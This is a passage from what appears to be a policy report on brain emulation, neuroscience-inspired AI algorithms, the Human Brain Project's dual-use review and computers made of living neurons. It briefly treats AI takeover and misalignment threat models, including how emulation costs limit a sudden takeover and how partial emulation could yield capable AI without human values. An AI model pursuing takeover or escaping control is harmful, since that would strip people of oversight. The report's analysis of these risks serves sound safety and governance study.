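Neither total is a good measure of danger, because an emulation of an adult would have that adult's abilities from the first second. If ten copies each ran for a day, their experiences would differ, and a regulator would also have to decide whether they were one model or ten.

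Fitting the model is closer to training in the usual sense. Shiu's team adjusted one number for the whole fly brain, while the Stanford model will presumably learn most of its behaviour from data. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to give a general estimate of the compute needed for fitting, because it varies too much with the model and the data. A developer might therefore not know before it starts whether fitting will cross a threshold.

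### Which technology arrives last

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg, who studies the risks of future technologies, argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the danger depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. If fast computers come last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society will have time to adjust as computing gets cheaper. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will already be cheap, and whoever completes the first emulation could soon run many fast ones. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. They were less confident that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

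Computing power for emulation seems to be arriving before the necessary data, which is the less comfortable order. The largest AI clusters can already perform enough operations to run the moderately detailed model, but the data to build it don't exist.

The cost of running an emulation makes a sudden takeover less likely. With current chips, the main constraint is memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse even when the synapse is inactive. One emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour. If the world has AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, as the AI 2027 scenario forecast, running 2,000 emulations of that size would take all of them.

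The emulations also wouldn't think thousands of times faster than people. Andregg writes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but an emulation can run only as fast as its processors can calculate each step and exchange spikes before the next. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, so at five times human speed it must finish within 20 microseconds. With 20,000 GPUs, calculating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. Better chips or simpler models would raise this limit, but the first emulations would probably run at close to human speed.

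Critics worry more about copying, with good reason. An employer or a government could scan one skilled and loyal person and run as many copies as it could afford, without having to train or persuade anyone else. The copies would also share weaknesses, so an argument or trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

Eckersley and Sandberg linked this danger to computer security. Emulation looks fairly safe if owners can protect their computers, and open research makes it safer still, but openness may increase the danger if computers are easy to break into. A thief who wanted an emulation's working state would have to copy at least 3 petabytes, which takes about four weeks at 10 gigabits per second, and would then need thousands of GPUs to run it. Someone who stole a leading AI model might need only 8 to 16 GPUs. For now, stolen emulations would be a problem mainly if the thief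 were a government or a very large company.

### Would an emulation be safer than other AI?

Supporters of emulation often present it as a safer route to advanced AI. Andregg writes that a successful upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". An emulation would inherit its values from a person, whereas developers of ordinary AI have to instil acceptable values and then find out whether they succeeded. We also have long experience of judging people's characters, but almost none of judging the characters of AI systems.

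This argument depends on a very accurate copy, and the hardest part to copy may be how the brain changes over hours and days. Psychoactive drugs and lack of sleep can alter mood and impair memory without changing the brain's overall wiring. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might begin as a recognisable person and gradually come to resemble someone on an unfamiliar drug. Short tests wouldn't detect this, so finding it would involve running a possibly distressed mind for months.

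Even a perfect copy wouldn't necessarily be trustworthy. People who seem decent in ordinary life sometimes abuse power, and no human has been copied, paused or run at five times normal speed. If a company altered the emulation to make it more intelligent, evidence about the original person's character would count for less.

Emulations might still be useful for safety research, because scientists could examine how a brain forms its values. But scientists can already study people's values through interviews and experiments, without destroying anyone's brain. The safety claim is plausible for a faithful emulation of a well-chosen person under outside supervision, but it is not a reason to exempt emulations from the tests that other capable systems have to pass.

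### The emulation and the person scanned

An emulation might also need protection from its owners. *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes that we assume any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, researchers should treat an emulated mouse as they would a living one. They might even be able to treat it better, since software could block the activity that causes pain without a drug's side effects.

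The argument for giving emulations the benefit of the doubt is that we can't see consciousness directly, and wrongly denying it could allow suffering on a large scale. One objection is that consciousness may depend on living tissue, so that even a perfect emulation would feel nothing. A practical objection is that if the label alone is enough to get the benefit of the doubt, a company can create moral claims by calling its model an emulation.

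Eon's fly shows how hard Sandberg's principle is to apply. Andregg told The Verge that his team thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense", and he has promised it a rich environment. Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. The model's design supports Mineault's view, since its neurons are silent when nothing stimulates them and it lacks hunger, hormones and long-term memory. The principle is more plausible for a system that has passed tests of its internal activity than for one that only contains a connectome.

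EU rules on animal experiments protect live vertebrates and animals such as octopuses, but not insects, so treating a virtual fly like a living one would give it almost no protection. Equal treatment would matter much more for a mouse emulation, because the rules protect living mice but have no provision for digital ones.

A human emulation would raise harder questions. Its owner could pause it, delete it, edit its memories or put it through the same unpleasant experience thousands of times. Building a smaller model that costs less to run might involve this kind of treatment, because engineers could run the emulation through years of experience to generate training data. Somebody would also have to decide whether the emulation could own property, refuse work or ask to be switched off.

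Every method that can resolve individual synapses across a whole brain destroys the brain, so scanning a living volunteer would kill them. Homicide laws in most countries would already prohibit this, though the question might be open to argument where assisted dying is legal. A project would more likely use brains from people who had agreed to donate them after death, although those scans might capture less detail.

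Consent to whole-brain emulation is difficult even when the donor agrees to the scan, because the emulation will live with the result and may change its mind. The donor also can't foresee every use of a file that lasts for centuries. An emulation with the donor's memories may believe it is the donor and expect to return to a marriage or a house. The scan is also neural data, which raises privacy questions for the donor's family.

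### Waiting or legislating early

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that a mouse project would cost $1 billion or more, and a human one $10 billion or more, in about a decade or later. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

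Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if that forecast is several years too early, highly capable AI will probably arrive before a human emulation.

There are several reasons to wait before regulating emulation. Society will probably have to deal with fast digital minds that can be copied before any come from a brain scan, and the rules it adopts for AI may cover much of the danger. Emulations will also have trouble competing with AI that does the same work for a tiny fraction of the price. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and a licensing system for them would mostly burden scientists studying worms and flies. Legislators would also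 have to define fidelity before researchers know which details of a brain matter.

The argument for early rules starts from the same forecasts. Capable AI could take over the tracing of neurons, design better experiments and speed up the modelling. But preparing the tissue would still take weeks, cultured neurons would need one to three months to mature, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. On very optimistic assumptions, this adds up to about six months from the arrival of such AI, though more than a year is more likely. The EU AI Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force. If a legislature waited for a convincing mouse emulation before acting, the first human scan might therefore begin before its rules took effect.

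Technical standards for an emulation's fidelity can wait, because there is too little evidence to write them well. Rules on who may consent to a scan, and on what an owner may do to the resulting emulation, depend much less on the science and could be written now. They would barely restrict researchers today, since nobody is scanning whole human brains for emulation. A mistake after the first scan could be irreversible for the donor and the emulation.

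A project to scan a human brain would also be unusually easy to find. Even with the faster method, finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, a large laboratory and exabytes of storage. An inspector could visit the site before the work began. After the scan, its useful content would fit into a few petabytes, and its owner could copy it to any country with a large enough data centre.

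## Algorithms taken from brain research

Researchers can study how a brain learns, write the method down as an algorithm and run it on ordinary chips without emulating the brain itself. Such an algorithm may fit into a few lines of a journal article, so anyone can copy it, and regulators would have no shipment to stop or laboratory to inspect.

### What AI has borrowed

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) gives two well-known examples. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that the visual cortex repeats the same kinds of feature detector across the field of view. Attention, which sets how much weight each part of a text gets in a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), resembles "covert attention", people's ability to concentrate on something without looking straight at it.

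The claim is stronger for convolutional networks, although engineers departed from biology there too. These networks use the same weights at every position in an image, and a brain has no known way to keep distant synapses identical. Engineers introduced attention in 2014 to help translation software find the relevant words in a sentence, and they might well have invented it without knowing neuroscience.

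Sometimes it is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. Reward-prediction error is a method of learning from the difference between what a learner expected and what it got:

error = reward now + reward predicted from here on − reward predicted a moment ago

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice, which counts as a reward of 1. At first it predicts no juice, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the monkey corrects its prediction by a fifth of the error each time, it predicts 0.2 after the first round, 0.36 after the second and about 0.99 after twenty. The juice then produces almost no error (1 + 0 − 0.99 = 0.01). The tone now produces an error of 0.99, because it arrives without warning and raises the prediction from 0 to 0.99. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is −0.99.

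Neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave in much the same way. In recordings that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues made famous in 1997, the cells fired when a monkey got unexpected juice. After the monkey learned that a tone came before the juice, the cells fired at the tone instead, and they stopped firing when the expected juice did not come.

But the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published the algorithm in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of animal learning and a mathematical technique called dynamic programming. The idea went from psychology to computer science and only then to neuroscience. Engineers already had the method when the dopamine recordings suggested that the brain uses something similar, though the finding encouraged them. An official who screened neuroscience papers for powerful algorithms in the 1980s would have missed this one.

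### Biology or scale?

In one tally of 20 major advances in machine learning since 1958, only two drew directly on neuroscience, the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks. Another five, including Sutton's method and attention, have a weaker connection, and the other 13 have none. Those 13 include backpropagation (the standard way to calculate corrections to the weights), the transformer and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. Others might classify a few of these differently, but both clear cases date from before 1990.

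*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* also finds that AI developers now take fewer new ideas from brain science because they have turned to larger GPU systems and more internet data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the two fields as "only loosely interconnected".

In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence released its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, loosely following the different speeds at which brain regions work. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, ahead of some far larger language models of the time. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, measured a score of 32% on a hidden set. It also found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as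 the two-speed design. Most of the gain came from letting the model refine its answer repeatedly, which doesn't depend on copying the brain.

The same year, the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a family of language models that can encode their internal signals as spikes. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters. Its developers reported that it began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times faster than a conventional model, mainly because its form of attention requires less computation. They trained it on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, not on neuromorphic chips. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. Alibaba had already trained it on up to 18 trillion, or 120 times as many, so conventional training accounts for nearly all of the computation behind SpikingBrain.

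Other researchers use recordings of brain activity as training data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes a speech model that researchers "brain-tuned" to match people's responses in fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. After this tuning, the model needed less data and performed better on unfamiliar material. If this works for larger models, AI companies will have a new reason to collect far more neural data than hospitals and laboratories need.

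The past record is good evidence that most neuroscience doesn't help AI developers, but it can't rule out an important exception. *NeuroAI and Beyond* identifies three weaknesses of current AI that neuroscience might help with: its inability to interact with the physical world, learning that leaves it brittle, and its inefficient use of data and energy. The first is overstated, since AI models already control robots. The point about data is more convincing, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on.

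A training method that needed a tenth of the data would cut a model's training computation tenfold, for example from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary improvements in algorithms, at their recent pace, would achieve the same saving in about two and a half years. Such a breakthrough would be important, but regulators will have to cope with an equivalent change even without one.

### The case against partial success

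Some people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity want scientists to stop trying to emulate the human brain because they worry about what the scientists would discover on the way. They don't object to a finished emulation. If it were faithful, it might be able to make itself more intelligent and still have human values, so it could help to prevent a catastrophe.

Before anyone emulates a whole brain, researchers will probably reproduce parts of it, such as the behaviour of one neuron over several days or the way a patch of cortex learns. If a part contributes to human intelligence, AI developers may be able to use it long before a complete emulation exists. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, because it would make AI more capable without producing a mind that people could trust.

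Suppose a team has copied the wiring of a cortex but can't measure how its synapses change overnight. The team could fill the gap by using machine learning to train the missing part until the system performs well. But a learning rule that works is easier to find than the one humans use. The more gaps the team fills this way, the less reason there is to expect the system to have human values.

An animal emulation could cause similar trouble. While its makers prepared to emulate humans, someone else could take an emulated mouse cortex, make a much larger version and train it on other tasks. A single secret project might avoid such leaks, but the work would probably need too many people to stay secret.

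AI companies are improving their models quickly without any help from emulation, which weakens the argument today. It would weaken the argument less if governments agreed to pause AI development, because they could monitor large data centres but would find it hard to monitor theoretical work. New algorithms from brain research could then make dangerous models possible on less hardware.

The argument also needs the parts to be useful by themselves. So far, AI developers have learned very little from simulations of neurons, even accurate ones. A team can copy a circuit without understanding it, and AI developers would usually need to understand it. But the critics have a good answer for projects that promise a complete human emulation. If such a project succeeds, it will have put human abilities into a computer, so it must have put some of them there at an earlier stage.

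### Mapping drives instead of intelligence

Some AI safety researchers accept this case against emulation but defend the mapping of connectomes. They divide the brain roughly into two parts. In their view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers might want to copy. Other regions, including the hypothalamus, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons that produce innate drives, such as hunger or the desire for company.

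They want to understand those drives because kindness presumably depends on them. If engineers knew how the brain makes people care about one another, they might be able to design an AI with similar motives. Neuroscientists now carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups are worth studying first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does.

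A map of the whole brain would include the cortex too. The defenders reply that it would add little there, because neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a piece of it in great detail. A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment, so it may contain what an animal has learned, but it doesn't record the process of learning.

They also argue that somebody will probably find a good learning algorithm whatever safety researchers do, because anyone who wants to build a powerful AI needs one. But developers can build a capable system without knowing how human compassion works, so we may never learn how it works unless someone sets out to find out.

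The critics doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be kept so separate. They think a person who doesn't understand how intelligence works can't understand what goals a very intelligent system will end up with, so research that is safe to publish probably won't solve the problem. They also point out that many AI researchers have justified work that made models more capable by promising larger gains in safety, and that funders have been bad at telling which promises to believe.

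That history justifies suspicion, but not refusing to examine a particular proposal. The two sides also want different things. People who mainly want to delay advanced AI have little to gain from research that might speed it up, while those who expect it to arrive anyway will accept a small acceleration for a better chance of making it safe. A funder who is unsure could fund research on the hypothalamus first and leave the cortex until later, which would provide much of the promised benefit while giving AI developers less to copy.

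### A day for $100 million

A rough calculation from 2026 suggests that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists would make that AI arrive about a day sooner. If so, neither side should expect emulation funding to affect AI timelines much.

The calculation multiplies two numbers. The first is neuroscience's contribution to AI progress, with a central guess of 3%. The second is the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would buy. Worldwide spending on research into how brains compute is put at $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of one year's total:

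0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

Lower and higher guesses for both numbers give a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

Two kinds of evidence support the figure of 3%. The first is the short list of advances that came from neuroscience. The second is a comparison of spending, and it is weak evidence. AI companies and laboratories spend perhaps $100–200 billion a year on research, against $2–4 billion for the relevant neuroscience. If brain research were much more useful to AI than its 2% share suggests, companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. But they can read published neuroscience without paying for it, so their spending is a poor measure of its value.

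The spending total is also uncertain, as the two ranges show. If the total is $3 billion a year, the answer falls to about nine hours.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a dollar spent on emulation helps AI developers only as much as a dollar spent on average neuroscience. The critics argue that emulation research is unusual because it aims to reproduce what makes people intelligent. If it were ten times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience, the estimate would rise from about a day to about eight days. A human emulation might also cost $10 billion instead of $100 million. Scaling up the central estimate for that cost alone gives about two and a half months, which is no longer negligible.

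An average also hides the possibility of a single important discovery. The same calculation considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings advanced AI forward by five years. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million buys 1/150 of a decade's research, and so a

0.2 ÷ 150 = 1 in 750

chance of a five-year jump. The average effect is still only 2.4 days. But someone who thinks that an early arrival would be catastrophic may care much more about the 1 in 750 than about the 2.4 days.

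The estimate is therefore useful for judging whether small grants to map worm and fly brains are a concern, and they probably are not. It is less useful for judging a large project to find the learning algorithm of the human cortex.

### Neuroscience as a source of safety

Brain research might also make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024) evaluates seven ways it could. These include copying how the brain represents information, training models on recordings of brain activity, building virtual bodies, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, published the work, so the foundation and the authors both had an interest in a positive answer.

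The evaluation follows a framework from the AI company DeepMind that divides safety into three problems: making a system behave well in unfamiliar conditions (robustness), making it pursue what its users actually want (specification), and checking that it works as intended (assurance).

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by one of the co-authors, illustrates robustness with a photograph of a chihuahua. An image-recognition model identifies the dog correctly, but after someone adds a pattern of noise that people can't see, the model confidently labels it a microwave. More data and computing power haven't solved this problem. The same noise doesn't fool people, and if neuroscientists could discover why, engineers might be able to build the same resistance into a model that steers a car or filters dangerous requests.

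For specification, researchers hope to learn how people work out what someone means from an ambiguous instruction. For assurance, they can draw on neuroscientists' decades of experience studying complex networks that nobody designed. The assurance proposal is the most immediately useful, because researchers can apply neuroscientists' methods to today's AI models without first making a discovery about the brain.

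The proposal doesn't assume that everything human is safe, and would copy only the useful parts. It acknowledges that scientists understand many of them poorly. We don't know why people resist such noise, how the brain balances competing rewards, or how we imagine other people's thoughts well enough to cooperate. Much of the proposal is therefore a case for more neuroscience research, whose safety benefits may come too late for the first very capable systems.

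Others have since taken up the idea. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* proposes adding actions, a hierarchy of parts and a memory for specific events to large models, partly to make them safer and easier to interpret. The Transmitter has also published an essay arguing that AI could learn from hunger because a few basic wants keep control of a much larger thinking system, which is close to the argument for mapping innate drives. The Foresight Institute now offers money for such work through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* and reviews applications every quarter.

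Much of this research would make AI more capable as well as safer. The brain-tuned speech model needed less data, which is a commercial advantage even if nobody uses it for safety. Customers would pay to fix all three weaknesses that *NeuroAI and Beyond* identifies. Critics of emulation complain that researchers sincerely describe work on "robustness" or "adaptability" as safety research when its main effect is to produce more powerful AI. The complaint has some force, though a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians in fog is both a better product and a safer one. Funders would learn more by asking whether developers would do the work anyway.

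### What could a rule attach to?

A scientist who discovers how the cortex learns can publish the finding in a journal without dealing with an AI regulator, because the EU AI Act exempts scientific research and export controls exclude published information.

Restricting publication itself would raise constitutional problems in some countries. In the 1990s, the United States required export licences for encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Strong encryption had spread around the world in the meantime.

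Review before publication could be voluntary, or a funder could require it. The US National Institutes of Health already has a category for life-science findings that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, "dual use research of concern". A reviewer of a paper on a dangerous virus can check whether it gives instructions for making the virus spread more easily. A paper on a learning rule is harder to judge. It might report that a simulated circuit with 500 neurons learns to sort shapes from five examples instead of fifty. Someone would have to train a large language model to find out whether the rule also works there, and the reviewer could hardly ask for that.

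Reviewers who stopped every paper that claimed faster learning would obstruct a large part of neuroscience to catch perhaps one important result a decade, but if they stopped only the obviously important ones, they would miss ideas whose value became clear years later. A delay would give regulators time to prepare only if no other laboratory made the same discovery in the meantime.

Professional norms would be easier to introduce, and some critics of emulation hope that treaties, academic customs and social stigma could together slow theoretical work on intelligence, even though nobody can stop people thinking. Neuroscientists would probably resist a norm that treated basic research on learning as shameful, since that research might also help people with dementia or brain injuries. Norms also work best on people who publish openly. A company that hires neuroscientists and keeps their findings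 secret has less to fear from academics' disapproval.

Funding conditions are easier to enforce because a funder can withhold money. But they bind only those who accept the money, and they work best when the funder can state clearly what it doesn't want. The EU tried such conditions with a large brain research project.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €400 million from the EU. Some 500 researchers in about 20 countries built brain simulations, virtual robots and neuromorphic computers, including earlier versions of the BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker machines. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, report that 4–5% of the budget went to research on ethics and society. That is roughly €16–20 million if they mean the EU's contribution.

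The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme required its projects to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Ulnicane (2020) explains in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* that applicants had to complete an ethics checklist, which became part of the grant agreement, and that the European Commission could check their compliance through reviews and audits. The rule allowed military organisations to take part and researchers to develop general-purpose technology that armies might also want, as long as the research itself was for civilian purposes.

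This condition did little to restrict algorithms. The Commission took its definition of dual use from export controls, which cover goods, software and technology. A scientist working on a theory of learning could honestly answer that the theory was none of these and had no military purpose. In *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), four of the project's ethics researchers argued that regulating intentions can hardly prevent later hostile use. For example, they expected brain mapping to lead to better algorithms for recognising faces in moving video, which would help with surveillance and could improve the targeting of autonomous weapons.

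The ethics team began work on a broader approach in 2015. At a March 2016 session listed in the Danish Board of Technology's *Seminar* (2016), a Heidelberg researcher reviewed neuromorphic computing. The physicist Jürgen Altmann then gave a commentary on high-performance computing, AI and robotics, whose title included "Strong Military Interests, Big Dangers for Peace and Security". The project also consulted 2,289 members of the public in 12 countries through online surveys and workshops, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*.

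The team published its opinion on "responsible dual use" on 21 December 2018. The opinion focused on harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the armed forces, rather than on whether research was civilian or military. It also covered "brain inspired developments" in computing, so it applied to the project's neuromorphic chips and simulations. The team recommended that the project assess its own research for harmful uses, consider conditions for working with institutions that receive military funding, and train its scientists. The team also asked the EU to look beyond researchers' intentions and to set up an advisory body for all EU-funded research with potential uses in those four areas.

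### What the reviewers could do

The project's leaders approved the opinion and created a Dual-Use Working Group. Each part of the project, including the neuromorphic and simulation teams, had one or more "ethics rapporteurs", usually researchers or managers who did the job alongside their normal work. They wrote a short annual report on possible misuse and discussed it with the ethics team and an independent advisory board.

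The ethics team also ran workshops in laboratories whose work seemed most likely to cause concern. About 20 people attended each, many of them doctoral students. The scientists suggested scenarios resembling science fiction, because these were close enough to their research to be provocative but distant enough to discuss freely. Ulnicane and colleagues report that the participating teams then changed how they described the possible consequences of their work.

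The working group met for about an hour every two months, or roughly 30 hours between its creation and the end of the project, for more than 100 laboratories. Ulnicane and colleagues describe it as a network for learning and discussion. They don't mention any power to stop an experiment, delay a paper or refuse someone access to a neuromorphic computer, and they give no example of research that the project abandoned because of a review. They acknowledge that the success of this approach is hard to measure. They also helped design and run it, and Ulnicane co-chaired the working group, so an outside evaluation might have been less favourable.

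Scientists and ethicists often disagreed about what the review was for. Many researchers associated ethics with getting approvals and filling in forms, and some asked for a checklist. The ethics team refused because it thought a list would encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking. Both positions are understandable, because a checklist would have missed unexpected uses, and an engineer with a deadline needs to know when the review is finished.

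Some researchers said that misuse of their work was unlikely, while others said that anybody can misuse anything. Neither answer helps to decide what to do about a particular algorithm. When rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, the colleagues sometimes took the question to be about military research and answered that there was no problem. Some may also have kept quiet because they feared for the future of their own research.

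The most practical disagreement was about openness. The project had promised to share its data and tools, and many scientists at the workshops worried about who would use them. Research Professional News reported the ethics team's conclusion that open science makes it harder to manage how people apply brain research. A computing centre can still check who applies for time on its neuromorphic machine, but the project has no similar control over who uses a learning algorithm it has published.

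The ethicists also differed in how much confidence they had in their methods. Ulnicane and colleagues emphasise education and dialogue, while *The Limits of Dual Use* notes that nobody had shown that self-regulation could shape troubling lines of research, let alone end them. The Human Brain Project's own review, *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), repeats that the boundary between civilian and military work is blurred, since armies fund research with civilian uses and also use civilian research. The project left an online tool, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, which helps researchers identify worrying uses of their work.

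The review's purpose was also too narrow for AI safety. It covered whether governments, armies or others might use a result to harm people, but not whether the result would make general AI systems more capable or easier to build with little computing power. A learning rule that halved the cost of training every chatbot could have counted as an ordinary civilian success.

A funder could easily add that question to its annual review. Most researchers would answer, usually correctly, that they don't know. The question would be more useful for the few projects that explicitly aim to reproduce human learning in a computer. Their funder could ask for early notice of any result that greatly reduces the data or computation needed for training, and could pay an independent team to test it on a larger model before publication.

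## Computers made of living neurons

An engineer who wants a machine to learn the way brains do can grow brain cells and connect them to a computer, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how brains learn.

### Giving a dish a task

The neurons often start as skin or blood cells from a donor. A laboratory reprograms these into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any type of cell, and then turns the stem cells into neurons. Some teams spread the neurons in a flat layer over a chip covered with electrodes. Others grow neural organoids, which are balls of tissue a few millimetres wide that organise themselves somewhat like a developing brain. Organoids can't grow much bigger because they have no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle starve.

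Software translates events in the task into pulses delivered through the electrodes, and the neurons' firing patterns into actions. The neurons also need feedback that depends on what they just did, because otherwise they only receive signals about a world they cannot affect.

### DishBrain

The best-known experiment used Pong, an arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected the game to either about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million grown from human stem cells.

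Eight electrodes formed a sensory area and delivered electrical pulses. The location of the pulses conveyed the ball's height, and their rate, from 4 to 40 a second, conveyed its distance. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and in another part moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second, and play continued. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

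Neurons in a dish can't be trained with a reward such as juice, so the team based the training on the free energy principle, a theory that any self-organising system acts to make its input more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to random pulses, and so hit the ball more often.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells | Neurons that received the ball's position | 138 |
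| Mouse cells | Neurons that received the ball's position | 101 |
| Resting cultures | Neurons that received no information | 42 |
| No cells | Electrical noise in the nutrient fluid | 80 |
| Simulation | Random numbers | 38 |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15. Only the two groups that received the ball's position improved, and in the later period both had longer rallies than all the controls. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but didn't do better, so extra movement doesn't explain the result.

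The test statistics give a rough size for the effect. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives

human cells: 10.44 ÷ √138 ≈ 0.89

mouse cells: 6.15 ÷ √101 ≈ 0.61.

The average gain for human cells was therefore about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains, which researchers would normally call a large effect. But the level of play was low, and the team counted anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally". The human cultures also started worse than most of the controls, so some of their improvement was catching up. The 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture aren't independent, so the published p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ overstates the certainty.

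A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time only if random pulses followed a miss. Those that got silence instead didn't improve, though they still did better than cultures for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. This is the best evidence that the neurons were responding to the consequences of their activity.

The experiment doesn't show that the free energy principle explains the result. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the regular burst after a hit might stabilise the connections between neurons, which would be a more ordinary form of plasticity. The cultures also seemed to start over each session, with no robust learning from one day to the next.

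### The word "sentience"

The article claims that the neurons showed sentience, which it defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A camera with a chip that learns its owner's gestures would arguably meet that definition. Most people, including most philosophers who work on the subject, use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and the Pong experiment did not test whether the neurons felt anything.

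*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by thirty scientists, describes a widespread negative reaction among researchers. The critics mainly object that claims of intelligence and sentience lack scientific support and mislead the public. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work "super cool" but called the results simple circuit responses. The objection is right about the wording, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for learning within a session.

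### What the companies sell

Kagan works for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that has since turned DishBrain into a product called the CL1. The CL1 costs about $35,000, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026. Capital Brief's *The Australian startup building computers out of human brains* calls the machine a "body in a box" because it has artificial kidneys and a waste system to keep the cells alive. DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* reported in April 2026 that customers anywhere could also program the neurons over the internet.

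In March, the company unveiled a small data centre of CL1 units in Melbourne. It was also building one in Singapore. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from competing with ordinary chips.

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents access to living neuron cultures for about $1,000 a month and gives some research groups free access. Customers upload code that stimulates the cells and receive their responses in real time. They don't have to say what they are using the neurons for.

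The most publicised demonstration of 2026 was a Cortical Labs video of 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character played clumsily and often died. It isn't clear how much of the playing the neurons did, because the ordinary software that translates their spikes into moves, called a decoder, can also learn. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) cites a warning in the notes of Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the code, that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning it starts choosing the moves itself. Cole added settings that remove the neurons' contribution so that others can test whether it matters.

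The same doubt applies to an experiment with Braille. A robot scanned raised letters, turned each into a distinct pattern of electrical pulses, and sent the pulses to organoids. A conventional machine-learning model then identified the letters from the organoids' activity, with 61% accuracy using one organoid and 83% using several. Because the pulse patterns were already distinct before they reached the tissue, the result shows that organoids can pass on information, but not that they recognised a letter.

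The most serious commercial argument for these computers is that neurons learn from little experience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, the standard AI method for learning games, and finds that the cultures did better when both had only a short time to play. But with more practice, an algorithm can learn to play Pong almost perfectly and then retain what it has learned, and no culture has done either.

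Academic groups mostly have other goals. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz, for example, want to use brain organoids to study how disease affects learning. The university describes their work as the first rigorous academic demonstration of goal-directed learning in such tissue.

### The donor's cells

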